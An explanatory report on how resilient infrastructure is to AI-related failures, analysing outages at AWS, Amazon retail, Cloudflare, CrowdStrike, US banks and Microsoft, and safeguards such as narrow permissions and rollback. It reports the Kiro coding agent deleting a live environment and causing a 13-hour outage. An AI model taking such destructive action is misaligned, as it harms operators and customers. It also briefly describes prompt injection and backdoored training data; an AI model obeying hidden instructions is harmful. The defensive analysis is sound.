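# Resilience of digital infrastructure to AI-caused disasters, and how to test it

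## What counts as an AI-caused failure and what resilience means

Digital infrastructure is the software, networks and data centres on which essential services such as electricity, drinking water, air travel and banking depend. Much of it now contains artificial intelligence (AI), or runs on settings and code that AI helped to write. When such a system fails, the damage may be confined to computers, or it may spread to physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Researchers who study resilience examine how faults spread to that equipment, what limits the harm, and how operators can test in advance whether those limits will hold.

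### A water plant and its computers

A drinking water plant might pump water from a river through filters, add chlorine with a dosing unit, and pump the water into a storage tank that feeds the town. Sensors measure flow, pressure and chlorine. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, reads those sensors continuously and adjusts valves and pump speeds, while operators watch from a control room. Computers that sense and control physical equipment are called operational technology. The plant also has an office network for email, billing and maintenance records, which exchanges data with the operational technology.

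AI can be used at every level of this arrangement. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and foreign agencies, gives the fullest account of these uses. At the lowest level, sensors supply the data that train the models. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or hold a process in a known safe state. In the control room, models check for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators. Across the site, models predict when machines will need maintenance or recommend settings. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly run on the office network, sometimes using data exported from the plant. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or changing settings,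 also mostly run there.

Nobody has a good count of how much AI is in use in critical infrastructure. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed reports on the energy, water and financial sectors and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, partly because operators feared errors in critical equipment. That finding is now two years old. CISA describes vendors that build AI into control devices, some of which may not work without an internet connection. Utilities are also writing rules for their own use of AI. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026) discusses a framework that Charlotte Water drew up with its employees.

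### Five routes from an AI system to physical harm

For resilience purposes, a failure is AI-caused when an AI system in normal use, the machinery that feeds it, or the AI system's absence triggers the loss. This can happen in five ways.

1. The AI issues a wrong control command. A model that misreads a fouled chlorine sensor could cut the dose while the water still needs it. Putting a person between the model and the valve helps only if the person notices. CISA warns that language models can fabricate plausible but false data, and concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

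2. An AI agent makes a bad change to software or settings. The agent never touches a pump. It deletes a database or rewrites a network rule, and equipment that relied on the old arrangement stops getting instructions. The outages at Amazon that AI tools helped to cause belong here.

3. Data produced for a model crashes other software. On 18 November 2025 this happened to Cloudflare (2025), a company whose network carries traffic for a great many websites. A change to database permissions made a routine query return duplicate rows. The query's output went into a file of "features", the traits from which a machine-learning model judges whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Cloudflare's traffic software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The swollen file broke that limit, and the software crashed on machines across the network.

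4. AI findings push people into hasty changes. Suppose an AI tool reports a dangerous flaw in a controller's software, the utility skips its usual trial and installs the fix everywhere at once, and the fix stops the controllers. False alarms can do similar damage. CISA lists them among the risks of AI in plants because they cause needless shutdowns and distract operators, who may then make mistakes of their own.

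5. An AI service stops, and whatever depends on it stops too. The Cloudflare crash had this effect as well: ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service, counted OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies it hit. A plant that leans on a model's recommendations must then manage without them, and CISA notes that its staff may by that time have lost the skill to run the equipment by hand.

Better models would remove only part of this risk. Cloudflare's model made no mistake, so a strict definition might exclude that outage. It still counts here because the file existed only to serve the model, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine every few minutes so that the model could keep up with new bots. Panic over a flaw reported by an AI tool can also do harm even when the flaw is real, and an accurate model doesn't help users while the service is offline.

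### Attacks that use AI as a tool

People can also use AI to attack infrastructure, which is a different problem. In July 2026 hackers targeted American water utilities. CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in at least 12 states, but none suffered significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). In August the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated tools against a widely used family of Siemens PLCs. According to Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026), AI saved these attackers time, whereas earlier intruders might have had to obtain the device itself or study its manuals. In some towns the hackers altered water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water.

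No utility's own AI failed in those attacks, so they are little evidence of how often AI systems fail in service, but they do show a safeguard in use. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities took their systems offline and switched to manual operation. Manual operation is a fallback mode, a reduced but safe way of running when the normal controller is unavailable or operators do not trust it. It would work equally well against a faulty dosing model. Taking PLCs off the open internet keeps intruders out but does nothing about a bad recommendation from the utility's own AI.

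Crichton and colleagues also distinguish malicious use of AI from the failure of AI that an operator has deployed. Some cases involve both. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a maintenance report, and the utility's AI agent carries them out. A person intends the harm, but a system the utility installed issues the bad command. Poisoned training data can have the same result, producing a model that behaves normally until some trigger appears. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) use the term "mixed" for such vulnerabilities, where outside pressure exploits or speeds up an internal weakness. An AI system might also disrupt infrastructure for ends of its own, which Jackson (2026) lists separately from human misuse in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND.

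During an incident, responders may be unable to make this distinction. Cloudflare's engineers first mistook their crash for an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. According to Jackson, one advantage of resilience measures is that most of them work even when no one knows who or what caused the problem.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

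Reliability, robustness and resilience are different properties, though in everyday speech the words are near-synonyms. Reliability is the chance that a system works without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep working correctly when inputs or conditions are abnormal. Resilience is the ability to limit the loss of service when something fails, and to recover.

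A chlorine controller is reliable if it runs for ten years without a fault. It is robust if it detects a stuck sensor and disregards its readings. The plant is resilient if, when the controller fails, the storage tank keeps the town supplied while an operator doses by hand. A system can have any one of these qualities without the others, and a very reliable controller may weaken resilience because operators get no practice at dosing by hand.

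The standard way to put a number on resilience comes from earthquake engineering. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003 to plot the quality of a service over time and measure the area between full service and the service people actually got:

L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Here Q(t) is the fraction of normal service at time t, t₀ is the moment of failure and t₁ is the moment of full recovery. If time is in hours, L is measured in service-hours, and one service-hour equals the complete loss of the service for an hour.

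Suppose a bad change leaves the water plant at 20% of normal output for 10 hours, and output then rises linearly to 100% over 5 hours. The flat stretch loses 0.8 × 10 = 8 service-hours and the triangular recovery loses ½ × 0.8 × 5 = 2, for a total of 10. If the plant has a fallback mode that holds output at 60%, the flat stretch loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the recovery loses ½ × 0.4 × 5 = 1. The total is then 5, half the original loss, even though repairs take just as long. If the plant instead kept its 20% floor but cut the flat stretch from 10 hours to 5, it would lose 6.

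Bruneau and Reinhorn meant the framework to extend beyond earthquakes to other infrastructure and to man-made disasters. They also use "resilience" more broadly, to include lowering the chance of failure, and treat robustness as one part of it. The narrower definition is more convenient for AI because it separates how often a model errs from what happens after an error.

The measure has two weaknesses. The score depends on what Q stands for, so a plant that delivers unsafe water at full pressure scores 100% if Q means pressure. The measure also treats all lost service-hours alike. Ten hours with no water and a hundred hours at 90% both lose 10 service-hours, but a hospital can keep running at 90% and might have to evacuate with no water. Reports therefore need to give the depth and length of an outage as well as the area.

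### Why a good average says little about disasters

Averages hide the same difference. A control system that drops out for a minute every day and one that fails only once a year, for about six hours, are both available roughly 99.93% of the time. The town never notices the daily minute because the storage tank covers it, but a six-hour outage may empty the tank.

Cloudflare described the November crash as its worst outage since 2019, and said that no other in more than six years had stopped most of its core traffic. The main disruption lasted a little over three hours. Even if those hours are counted as a total loss, availability over the six years works out at about 99.99%. The figure would have been higher still before the crash, but nobody could have predicted the crash from it, because the cause was a latent defect, a fault that is already present but does no harm until particular conditions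 occur together. The query was written as if only one database would ever be visible to it, which was true until someone changed the permissions.

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish two sorts of uncertainty. Training data and probability models can represent the ordinary variation in a process, such as the daily swing in demand for water. They work poorly for what Sharma and Pursiainen call systemic surprise, meaning crises and cascading failures (in which each part that stops overloads or disables others) unlike anything in the data. An AI system with an excellent record of handling ordinary variation may have no record of handling systemic surprise.

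### Two ways researchers frame the problem

Jackson assumes that surprises will happen, building on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and whose processes are so fast and closely linked that nobody can isolate a failed part in time. AI agents behave unpredictably and act quickly, and companies are adding them to systems that already fit this description. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents", and argues that prevention is necessary but will not be enough.

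Infrastructure therefore needs measures to contain failures. Operators can cap the rate at which an agent acts, narrow its permissions, and log its actions under its own identity. Data centres can develop ways to shut off one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting power to other customers. Above all, Jackson wants operators to keep older or manual modes of operation, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain.

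Jackson defends that cost on economic grounds, arguing that the long-run value of AI is its benefit minus the cost of its accidents. If AI brings a country 100 a year and accidents take back 90, cutting accident costs by 5% raises the net gain from 10 to 14.5. If accidents take back only 10, the same 5% raises it from 90 to 90.5. So the economic case is strong only if accidents are expensive, and Jackson grants that incidents so far have been fairly modest and have mostly hurt whoever caused them. Perrow's argument cannot settle this because it gives no accident rate, and an inevitable accident could still be fifty years away. A cheap fallback seems justified to me regardless, but justifying an expensive one requires evidence about how frequent and severe accidents are.

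Sharma and Pursiainen propose bounded autonomy, which matches the degree of human control over an AI system to the task. The system acts alone, within fixed safety limits, on work that is too fast for people, such as balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds. During steady operation, a human is "on the loop", supervising and able to interrupt. For decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after an outage, a human is "in the loop" and the system cannot proceed without approval. In a crisis, humans are "in command" and set the goals and limits and make the trade-offs. One plant may use several modes at once and switch between them.

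The scheme is conceptual and has not been trialled. Its weak point is the handover, which gives people control when conditions are strangest. The paper notes that stress and overload degrade human judgement at such times, and it calls for simulation training and exercises to compensate. Tests are needed to show whether operators who have spent years watching a machine can take over from it in minutes.

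### Kinds of evidence

No single method can test all of this. A drill on a live water system must stop short of contaminating the supply, and a proof about a valve controller doesn't show whether the night shift knows where the manual switch is. There are seven kinds of evidence on resilience, each suited to a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Investigations of real outages | How did a failure start, and how did it spread? |
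| Operating records | How often do failures occur in normal service? |
| Laboratory experiments | How do AI agents, backup systems and human operators behave when something goes wrong under controlled conditions? |
| Mathematical proof | Can a design ever reach a forbidden state, if its assumptions hold? |
| Simulation | How might a rare failure spread through a system too important to break? |
| Deliberate faults and live drills | Do the real system and its staff recover when someone disables part of it on purpose? |
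| Regulatory assessment | Is the evidence as a whole good enough to permit a stated use? |

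## Outages that AI tools helped to cause

Investigators trace an outage back to what started it using system logs, records of who ran which command, and the recollections of staff on duty. Outsiders rarely see that material. Cloudflare published a minute-by-minute account of its 2025 crash, but Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA issued only short statements about their outages, and most other details came from leaks and unnamed sources.

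### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025 and then pressed its own engineers to use it, with a target of 80% using it every week. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up of computers and settings in which the service ran, which caused a 13-hour interruption, mainly in China. This account comes from four people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times, as relayed in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, one source said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

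Amazon confirmed a smaller disruption. In February 2026, a spokesperson told Reuters that the event had interrupted one cost-management feature. An Amazon blog post identified the feature as Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and said the interruption affected one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customers asked about it.

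Amazon attributed the outage to a misconfigured role. On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". AWS never released its internal report, so outsiders can't tell whether someone approved a request from Kiro or the role let it act without asking.

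The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon's post doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and a role with overly broad permissions is compatible with what the four sources described. The accounts disagree mainly about a second outage. Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been at the centre of at least two recent disruptions, and Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder reports that Amazon also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". That wording suggests there was a second incident that customers did not see.

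### Amazon's shopping site, March 2026

Three months later Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. During one of them, on Thursday 5 March, shoppers spent six hours unable to check out, open their account details or see prices. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, presents both the leaked documents and the company's replies.

In a document for a meeting the following Tuesday, staff had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the line before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the executive who ran the meeting, acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established. Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the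 site.

Amazon replied that no incident had involved code written by AI and only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company called the meeting a routine weekly review and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

These statements could all be true. The wiki incident involved an AI-assisted change but no AI-written code. Adding friction to every critical deployment is different from requiring approval specifically for users of AI. The deleted line described a pattern over two quarters or more, while Amazon's count of one seems to refer to the recent incidents, so neither refutes the other. The deletion doesn't show whether the line was accurate, because managers may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or the draft's author may have had little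 evidence for it.

In this case, the error reached the website even though a person stood between it and the agent. An engineer who opened the wiki page directly might have noticed that it was old, but the agent's answer may not have included a warning about the page's age.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's crash began when duplicate rows pushed a data file for its bot-detection model past a fixed size limit. Cloudflare published this sequence:

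| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the permissions on a database |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic starts to return errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two dependent services around the failing software |
| 13:37 | They become confident that the model's data file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop new copies of the file and confirm that an old copy works |
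| 14:30 | The old copy reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last affected services recover |

The automated test caught the failure within three minutes, and once engineers had a working file they needed only six minutes to deploy it. They spent most of the three hours finding the cause. The engineers were introducing the permissions change to one part of the database cluster at a time, and the query that built the file ran every five minutes. The file was bad whenever an updated part of the cluster answered the query, and good otherwise. The network therefore crashed, recovered and crashed again, which looked to the engineers more like an attack than a software bug.

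Cloudflare made the database change in small steps, but it sent each bad file that resulted to every machine at once. The change was meant to make the system safer by giving database users more precise access rights, so that one user's bad query would not affect others.

The company was also running two generations of its traffic software. The newer one checked the size limit but had no code to handle the resulting error, so it crashed. The older one kept running and gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which caused websites that used the score to block bots to turn away many real people. Wrong scores can be harder to notice than a crash because they can look normal.

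Nobody seriously disputes Cloudflare's account, and outside measurements support it. ThousandEyes (2025) saw failures start at about 11:30. The servers were reachable but returned errors when the bot-management feature tried to evaluate a request.

### US banks and the NSA, November 2026

On Monday 16 November 2026, thousands of people reported trouble reaching their accounts at several large US banks or sending money through Zelle, a payment service the banks own. By the next day NSANet, the NSA's internal network for classified information, was down. Microsoft's email and the US air traffic system had failed the week before. According to an explanation that soon spread, AI had found so many security flaws that organisations were rushing out patches (software updates that fix such flaws), and some of the patches had broken systems.

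The organisations that had the outages said the least, and neither mentioned AI. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug in an on-premise hardware system" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). The bank said the problem was its own and affected other banks only if they were party to a transaction with it. The NSA acknowledged "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements are compatible with the popular explanation but don't confirm it, since a patch can introduce a bug and routine maintenance often includes patching.

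The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that many organisations were patching old systems at around the same time and that "there are things like this that happen" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, spoke of new technology placed "on top of really old computer systems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Neither man said in the quoted remarks that AI had found the flaws.

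Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, did make that connection, saying in a statement that AI was finding vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and creating "enormous pressure" to patch them immediately, often all at once. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that Warner called the assessment preliminary, named no affected systems and disclosed no technical findings. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Warner's team went further, linking botched patches to the NSA outage and to the "banking outages".

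The boldest version of this claim came from three unnamed people familiar with private conversations. They told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed US outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. Stanciuc (2026) repeats the claim in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but cautions that it is unverified. Tangermann's headline on the same day did not include that caution.

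These accounts can't be counted as several independent confirmations, because Warner's staff and the Washington Sun's sources may have drawn on the same briefings. The reports also disagree on basic facts. Forlini lists Bank of America among the banks that suffered outages that week, while Bussewitz and Sweet reported that its services had no issues on the Monday. As IANS observes, neither the NSA's statement nor the aviation regulator's establishes that AI-driven updates were a shared cause.

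There is much better evidence for the pressure to patch than for its role in outages. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. Microsoft's monthly update that October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. Nobody has published evidence linking a particular patch to a particular outage. That evidence would have to include a named patch, the time someone installed it, and logs showing that the service failed afterwards and recovered when engineers removed or corrected the patch.

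### Deciding whether AI was a cause

Investigators commonly start with a "but for" test, which asks whether the outage would have happened without a particular event. The best evidence comes from reversing the suspected cause. Cloudflare's engineers put the old file back and traffic recovered, which is strong evidence that the new file caused the outage. Timing is weaker evidence, because busy companies change something almost all the time and any outage will follow some change.

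Most outages have several causes, each of them necessary. Cloudflare's outage required a permissions change, a query that assumed only one database was visible, a size limit and an unhandled error. So naming one cause as "the root cause" is often a choice about where to stop investigating.

On the reported facts, the Kiro outage required both Kiro's broad role and its deletion of the environment. Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error". The user does seem to have erred, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role. But that doesn't rule out AI error as well, because the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had made a small repair instead.

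Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. That is true, and conventional automation can do worse. Amazon blamed a bug in conventional automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo. Gizmodo replies that a person could have made Kiro's error but in this case didn't. Neither point shows how often such errors happen, which is what matters for resilience. An engineer with the same role and the same fault to fix might delete a live environment once in ten thousand attempts, or once in fifty. An agent has its own rate, and nobody outside Amazon knows either figure.

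Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To support a stronger conclusion, it would have to compare changes of similar difficulty made with and without AI, and count near misses as well as outages. Otherwise, the comparison would leave out small incidents that staff fix quietly.

The public argument was partly about who, or what, is responsible when an agent errs, which GeekWire describes as the underlying question. "User error" is one answer. Blame might reasonably fall on the engineer, on whoever set up the role, or on managers who wanted 80% of staff using the tool each week. An operator trying to prevent the next outage has a more practical need to know which cause is easiest to remove. Amazon's diagnosis holds up well on that point, because limiting a role's permissions is quick and protects against careless people as well as faulty agents.

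The retail wiki incident and the November outages are harder to classify. The agent's advice was a "but for" cause of the wiki incident if the engineer would otherwise have looked up the right procedure, but not if the engineer would have read the same old page. In the November outages, even on Warner's account, the flaws were real and AI made no error. AI would count as a cause only because it changed how many fixes people had to install and how fast.

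### How the number of changes raises the risk

Suppose that each change to a system has the same small chance p of causing an outage, independently of the others. One change does no harm with probability 1 − p. All of n changes do no harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one outage) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each change independently has a 0.1% chance (p) of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, for 50 changes and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, for a thousand. The other columns of this table show the results for safer and riskier changes.

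| Number of changes | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 86% |

The 0.1% is an illustration, since organisations rarely publish their real rates, but the pattern holds for any small p. An organisation that goes from 50 changes to 1,000 must make each change about 20 times safer to keep its original level of risk. In 2026, though, p was probably rising along with n. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff "don't always have time to fully test every update because there are so many". When p and n both rise, an organisation moves down and to the right in the table.

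The formula also leaves out interactions between changes. A patch that is harmless alone may cause problems when combined with another. Fifty changes contain 1,225 possible pairs, and a thousand contain 499,500, which is far too many to test. Vendors also often bundle fixes, so no customer installed Microsoft's 1,400 fixes separately, and the formula can't turn that figure into a probability. But a customer who removes a bundle because one fix broke something may lose the other fixes in it.

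Stanciuc reports that administration officials considered the November outages unconnected, and Skinner and Miller (2026), in *NSA Down*, found no evidence tying the incidents together. Warner, however, saw a common pressure behind them. The arithmetic shows how both views can be right. If many organisations start making changes more often in the same months, outages will cluster even though no fault passes from one system to another.

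### Narrow permissions and a second person

An operator can make each change less likely to fail, limit how much it can damage, or reduce how long the damage lasts. Narrow permissions limit the damage by reducing the blast radius, or how much of a system a single failure or bad change can affect. An agent repairing a cost-reporting tool might be allowed to read the tool's logs and restart its servers, but not to delete anything. The agent should also have its own role. If it uses an engineer's role, it gets every permission the engineer has built up, and the logs don't show whether the agent or the engineer took an action.

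Narrow roles are tedious to maintain, so each time an agent fails for lack of a permission, someone is tempted to grant a broad one. Operators can reduce the temptation by granting extra permissions that expire automatically after an hour. These limits would not have prevented Cloudflare's outage, because the query that caused it did only what it had permission to do.

After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A second engineer who saw a plan to delete a live environment would quite likely have stopped it. But review depends on what the reviewer can see. Amit Shah, founder of the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A reviewer who checked the retail engineer's plan against the same outdated wiki would have approved it.

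Reviewers also run out of time. Carefully reading 1,000 changes at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, more than six weeks' work for one person. Under that load, people begin to approve changes by habit. It seems better to require approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and changes that reach every machine, and to rely on the other safeguards for the rest.

### Staged rollout and the CrowdStrike update

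A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of a system first and extends it further only if nothing breaks. The change may be just as likely to contain a fault, but the fault harms fewer machines before somebody notices.

The best-known example of what happens without staging is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI agents. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs inside the core of Windows, where a crash brings down the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC that day, the company sent a new data file to its customers' machines to help detect a type of attack. The file called for 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, by Microsoft's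 estimate, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

CrowdStrike already let customers hold back new versions of its program, but files of this kind went to everyone at once because they dealt with new threats. According to the company's root-cause report the following month, it has since added staged rollouts for these files. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the other 99% would never have received it. A year later, Cloudflare also lacked staged rollouts for a data file of its own.

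Staging may miss a fault if the first group lacks the kind of machine that triggers it, so that group must resemble the rest. Some faults appear only under heavy load or on a particular date, and an hour-long trial will miss them. Operators must also stage the consequences of a change, which Cloudflare did not do.

### Rollback and backups

Rollback returns a system to its state before a change. In an automatic rollback, software monitors a measure such as the error rate and restores the previous version when the measure gets worse, without waiting for anyone to work out why. According to Cloudflare's timeline, its automated test detected a problem at 11:31, and the company restored the old file across its network at 14:30. An automatic system might have restored the file within minutes, but it would also have had to block new files, because the faulty query would otherwise have sent another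 bad one at its next run. Cloudflare's plans after the crash included more global kill switches, which let engineers turn off a feature everywhere, and stricter checks on files that its own systems generate.

Rollback needs a machine that still works. CrowdStrike's faulty file made many computers crash each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to go to them and delete the bad file by hand. Rolling back a security patch also brings back the flaw it fixed.

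A deletion may leave nothing to roll back to. Operators then depend on backups, and an agent with wide permissions may be able to delete those too. Operators can prevent this by keeping copies in a separate account that the agent can't access, under a rule that stops anyone from erasing them for a fixed period, say 30 days. The rule has to bind administrators as well, or an agent using an administrator's role could lift it. For a service like Cost Explorer, the settings matter as much as the data, because staff can't quickly rebuild an environment without a record of how its parts fitted together.

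### The cost of waiting

All of these safeguards take time, and a known security flaw stays open to attack while its patch waits in a queue. Releasing the patch makes the flaw easier to find, because attackers can compare the old software with the new to work out what was fixed, and AI speeds that up. Steinhauer accepts that rushed fixes break things but still defends patching, comparing it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse.

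Whether to wait one more day depends on four quantities. Let d be the reduction in outage risk from another day of testing, O the cost of an outage, h the chance that someone exploits the flaw during that day, and B the cost of a break-in. Waiting is worthwhile if

d × O > h × B

Suppose a day spent testing a patch cuts the risk of an outage from 0.1% to 0.05%, and an outage would cost $1 million. That testing is worth $500. If an internet-facing server has a 0.1% chance of a break-in that day, and a break-in would cost $10 million, waiting costs $10,000 and the operator should patch now. If a pump controller with no outside connection has a 0.001% chance of an equally expensive break-in, waiting costs $100 and the operator should test first. A single rule for both machines, such as "patch everything tonight" or "test everything for a month", would be a mistake.

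Operators can make the choice less stark by patching in stages: a few internet-facing servers within the hour, the rest of them that day, and isolated equipment later in the week. In the meantime, turning off the vulnerable feature or blocking access to it may remove much of the danger. That takes people who know the systems well, and the systems are often old. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing computers that were not designed for today's threats.

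Steinhauer hopes the problem is temporary, and that discoveries of flaws will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying weaknesses in their software. That will happen only if engineers remove old flaws faster than new software introduces more. Microsoft's 1,400 fixes in October were a record, so the peak had not clearly passed by then.

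## How a software outage reaches people and machines

The outages that AI tools helped to cause at Amazon mostly affected only computer systems. A software failure hurts people or stops machines only when something in the physical world depends on the software. Two failures reached the physical world in November 2026, a few days before the bank and NSA outages. Microsoft's email service went down for almost a day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country for more than four hours.

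Investigators traced neither failure to AI. Microsoft described its outage as unrelated to "cyber or AI / agents", according to *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault into a hospital trip* (Adamya Sharma, 2026). In the FAA case, people suspected AI, but officials ruled it out. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy faced questions that evening about SMART, an AI system the agency had recently introduced. He said SMART gives recommendations to air traffic controllers but has no connection to the main systems they use to track aircraft, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026). Homeland Security Secretary Mullin said investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference, though they were still investigating.

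Both cases are still relevant to AI failures. Once a fault spreads beyond the computer where it began, it usually appears as overload, missing messages or unreliable data. Downstream equipment reacts to these the same way whatever caused them.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

Exchange Online is the email service in Microsoft's office software package, Microsoft 365. Users reach their mailboxes through network gateways, servers that receive traffic and pass it on. According to Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, a latent defect in Windows disabled many of these gateways on 12 November. The defect, which existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, made servers stop responding when their load rose.

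Three conditions together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced the number of gateways in use; traffic from Microsoft's chat and meeting app, Teams, had shifted onto the Exchange gateways; and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, and it would have done no harm without the defect. As gateways stopped responding, the service automatically moved their traffic to the working gateways, which then ran into the same defect.

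Microsoft's preliminary report of 15 November explains why testing missed the defect. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the defect to a July update built specifically for the gateways. The defect caused lock contention, which happens when processor cores have to wait to use shared data because a lock lets only one core use it at a time. Up to 7 cores can be waiting on an 8-core machine and up to 63 on a 64-core machine, and the waiting itself may use processor time. Newer, more powerful servers were therefore affected more. Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker hardware with fewer cores, and the test traffic differed from real traffic, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

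The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, so a staged rollout would probably have missed the defect too.

More than 80% of the gateways stopped responding within two hours. Microsoft had barriers that should have confined the failure to one region, but they failed, and the preliminary report did not explain why. Exchange Online could not switch to another route because it carries too much traffic.

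Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, and Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for so broad a failure. Its rollback tools also could not quickly undo a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the outage began, and brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which follows the final report, puts the end of the disruption at 16:10 UTC that day, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it started. Some customers recovered sooner, and *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) describes an interruption of nearly 18 hours.

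Microsoft changed its explanation of the outage as it learned more, so anyone who counts the causes of outages from first announcements will get some of them wrong. On 13 November it blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity. Two days later it blamed the July update, and attributed the loss of nearly 14% of gateway capacity to an unrelated fault the day before. In its final report, it attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance instead. Office Watch, relying on the preliminary report, told readers that no email had been lost, but Microsoft acknowledged in the final report that some messages never arrived, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

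### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 85, for a total of 850. If one fails, the other nine carry about 94 each, and users notice nothing. If two fail, the other eight would have to carry about 106 each, which is more than they can handle, so they fail too and users lose the service completely.

More generally, let n servers of capacity c each carry a load a. If k of them fail and the rest share the work equally, each survivor carries n × a ÷ (n − k). The survivors can cope only if that is no more than c, which means

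k ≤ n × (1 − a/c)

If ten identical servers share a load equal to 85% of their combined capacity, the group can lose one server but not two, because the remaining eight would have only 80% of the original capacity.

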